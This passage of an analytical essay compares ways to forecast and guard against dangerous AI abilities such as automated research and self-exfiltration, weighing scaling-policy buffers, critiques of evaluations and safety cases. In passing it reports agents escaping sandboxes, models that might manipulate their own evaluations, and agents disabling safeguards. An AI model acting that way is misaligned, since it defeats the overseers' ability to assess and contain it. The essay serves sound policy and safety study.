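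Employees' own estimates don't settle the question. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, about double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if these figures are right, they don't mean that progress is 12 times as fast, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments.

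Better tests would help, but models may outgrow them too. The title of METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues with a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

An outside review of one model may also arrive when the developer should already be testing the next. METR published its review 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. If effective compute rose 81-fold a year, it would have grown 3.9 times in that period, almost exactly one testing interval under the 2023 policy.

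A company may also have reasons not to recognise a crossing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi predicts that a leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects a developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. If both predictions are right, the official date of a crossing will partly reflect the company's view of the danger, and a forecaster would have to predict that view as well as the model's ability.

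Replication is easier to observe than research speed because it produces a working copy of the model on another machine. But testers who agree that a model has replicated could still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold, because the strength of this evidence depends on how realistic the test was.

### The case for trends with buffers

Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024 built their policies on the idea that regular tests and a margin for error can give a developer usable warning. Their best argument is that a developer needs only some assurance that models won't go from harmless to dangerous when effective compute grows to four or six times that of the last model tested. The developer doesn't have to predict the year in which models will be able to escape.

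Some evidence suggests that forecasts can reach that far. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method forecast abilities that appeared with up to 4.3 times more compute, and hints have worked over much larger gaps for school mathematics. In AISI's tests, the skills behind replication improved over more than two years, so a developer watching the scores would have had plenty of warning.

Such a warning doesn't show how much time is left. Once a test has raised a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level, the developer needs a harder test to find out how close the danger is, and by 2026 Anthropic's harder tests had saturated too. The abilities that most need a buffer may also be the ones that rise too steeply for it to help. Two examples are the Opus results and the abrupt gains in hacking that AISI recorded in April 2026.

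Defenders can reply that a saturated test is a warning, and that the developer should respond by installing the safeguards instead of arguing about the exact distance to the threshold. This is a good reply, but the approach then depends on the developer's commitment to act. Anthropic's 2023 policy made that commitment unconditionally, but its 2026 policy does not. The buffer also has to be larger for abilities that rise more steeply, and a very large buffer amounts to requiring the safeguards now.

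### The case against relying on tests

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that no safety buffer can work as intended. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but can't establish an upper bound, reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risk from autonomous systems. They consider these limits fundamental to current methods, so they think more careful testing would help only a little. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on tests as the main way of keeping AI safe.

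Barnett and Thiergart argue, in effect, that nobody knows g in the inequality above. The developer picks a buffer of six but can't show that its tests underrate the model by less than 1.5, and running the same tests again won't reveal the error. The incidents of 2026 support their argument, because no test of single agents would have predicted what OpenAI's agents did together, and Anthropic's pre-release testing had missed how badly its models could behave.

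Part of Gabriel Mukobi's objection in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024) is that even a test that improves people's understanding of a risk may not reduce it, because companies find it hard to keep their commitments and others find it hard to enforce them. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example. Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

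Capability tests still help in judging the next model, even though they can't set an upper bound on its abilities. Engineers learn a lot from testing bridges, though no test proves that the next bridge will stand, and a policy needs a tolerable probability of error, not proof. The lack of an upper bound also doesn't make every ability equally likely. In 2023, METR watched its agents fail and correctly concluded that they were far from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

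Barnett and Thiergart don't propose abandoning the tests, however. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, they recommend that regulators make developers state the assumptions behind their tests, such as adequate elicitation, and stop development if they can't justify them. That answers the charge of ignoring evidence but leaves open how strong a justification must be. A strict standard would have stopped every leading developer in 2024, since Barnett and Thiergart thought that many of the assumptions could not then be well justified, while a lenient one would permit the kind of argument in February's risk report that METR found inadequate.

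### The case for safeguards that survive a wrong forecast

Developers who can't be sure when a model will become dangerous could try to make the date matter less. A company whose weights are secure against the most capable attackers doesn't need to know whether its next model will be able to exfiltrate itself this year or next. Anthropic now takes this approach in much of its policy. For models that are heavily relied on and have broad access, it recommends that developers argue that sabotage won't lead to catastrophe. At first the argument may rest mainly on what the models can't do. As that gets harder to show, it would draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring of the models inside the company, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. AISI similarly offers RepliBench results as one component of a safety case.

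This approach is especially attractive for self-exfiltration because two of Leike's three routes involve employees and the third involves security holes. A company can guard against all three without forecasting anything.

But safeguards also fail, sometimes without the company noticing. The ai.rud.is commentary reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that are supposed to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes failed to contain its agents. Adding a second safeguard helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Two safeguards that each miss one attempt in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they failed independently, but an agent with administrator access might switch both off.

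The safeguards also have to be strong enough for the model they contain, so developers still need to assess what the model can do. Anthropic warns that models able to automate research might be able to manipulate the evidence people use to assess them, so analysts should consider whether much of that evidence is suspect. Some safeguards take years to put in place. Anthropic's plans for models at that level include "moonshot" security projects and a complete record of all important AI development inside the company. Deciding when to start them requires at least a rough forecast of when models will reach that level.

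In Zvi's reading, the central principle of version 3 is trust, because Anthropic decides what counts as a strong argument and can change the policy at any time. Anthropic's answer is outside review, and it acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. METR's reviews come closest to this so far. They exposed real weaknesses, but METR cannot stop a release.

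### Where the disagreement lies

All of these camps want developers to keep testing, and none of them thinks that a passed test proves a model safe. They disagree about what should happen when the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous.

Three kinds of rule lead to different outcomes for Anthropic's models of July 2026. If a policy like those of 2023 had covered automated research, a plausible crossing of an early-warning threshold would have been the signal to install the next set of safeguards, or to pause until they were ready. Under the rule that Barnett and Thiergart recommend, Anthropic would have to justify the assumptions behind its tests, and failing to do so would be enough to halt development. Under version 3, Anthropic could continue because it argued that the risk was low, and METR agreed, though it doubted the claim about the threshold.

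Better forecasts would narrow part of this disagreement. Evidence that scores on replication tests rise gradually across several generations of models would make the case for a sixfold buffer much stronger, while evidence of a steep rise would do the same for Barnett and Thiergart's position. Forecasts can't settle whether a developer should stop when its rivals won't, which is the problem Anthropic cites as its reason for abandoning its unconditional commitment. Barnett and Thiergart look to regulators to impose the halt, which would apply to the rivals as well. Anthropic also says it wants governance of all the leading developers, so the two are closer on this point than their policies for a single company suggest.

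The consequences of being wrong should also affect where the burden of proof falls. A company that recognises an acceleration in its research four months late has lost time but can still slow down, whereas it may have no way of finding all the copies if it recognises self-exfiltration that late. It is therefore consistent to accept a strong argument and a late review for research acceleration while demanding a large buffer and working safeguards for self-exfiltration. None of the three companies' current policies makes that distinction by giving self-exfiltration its own threshold.
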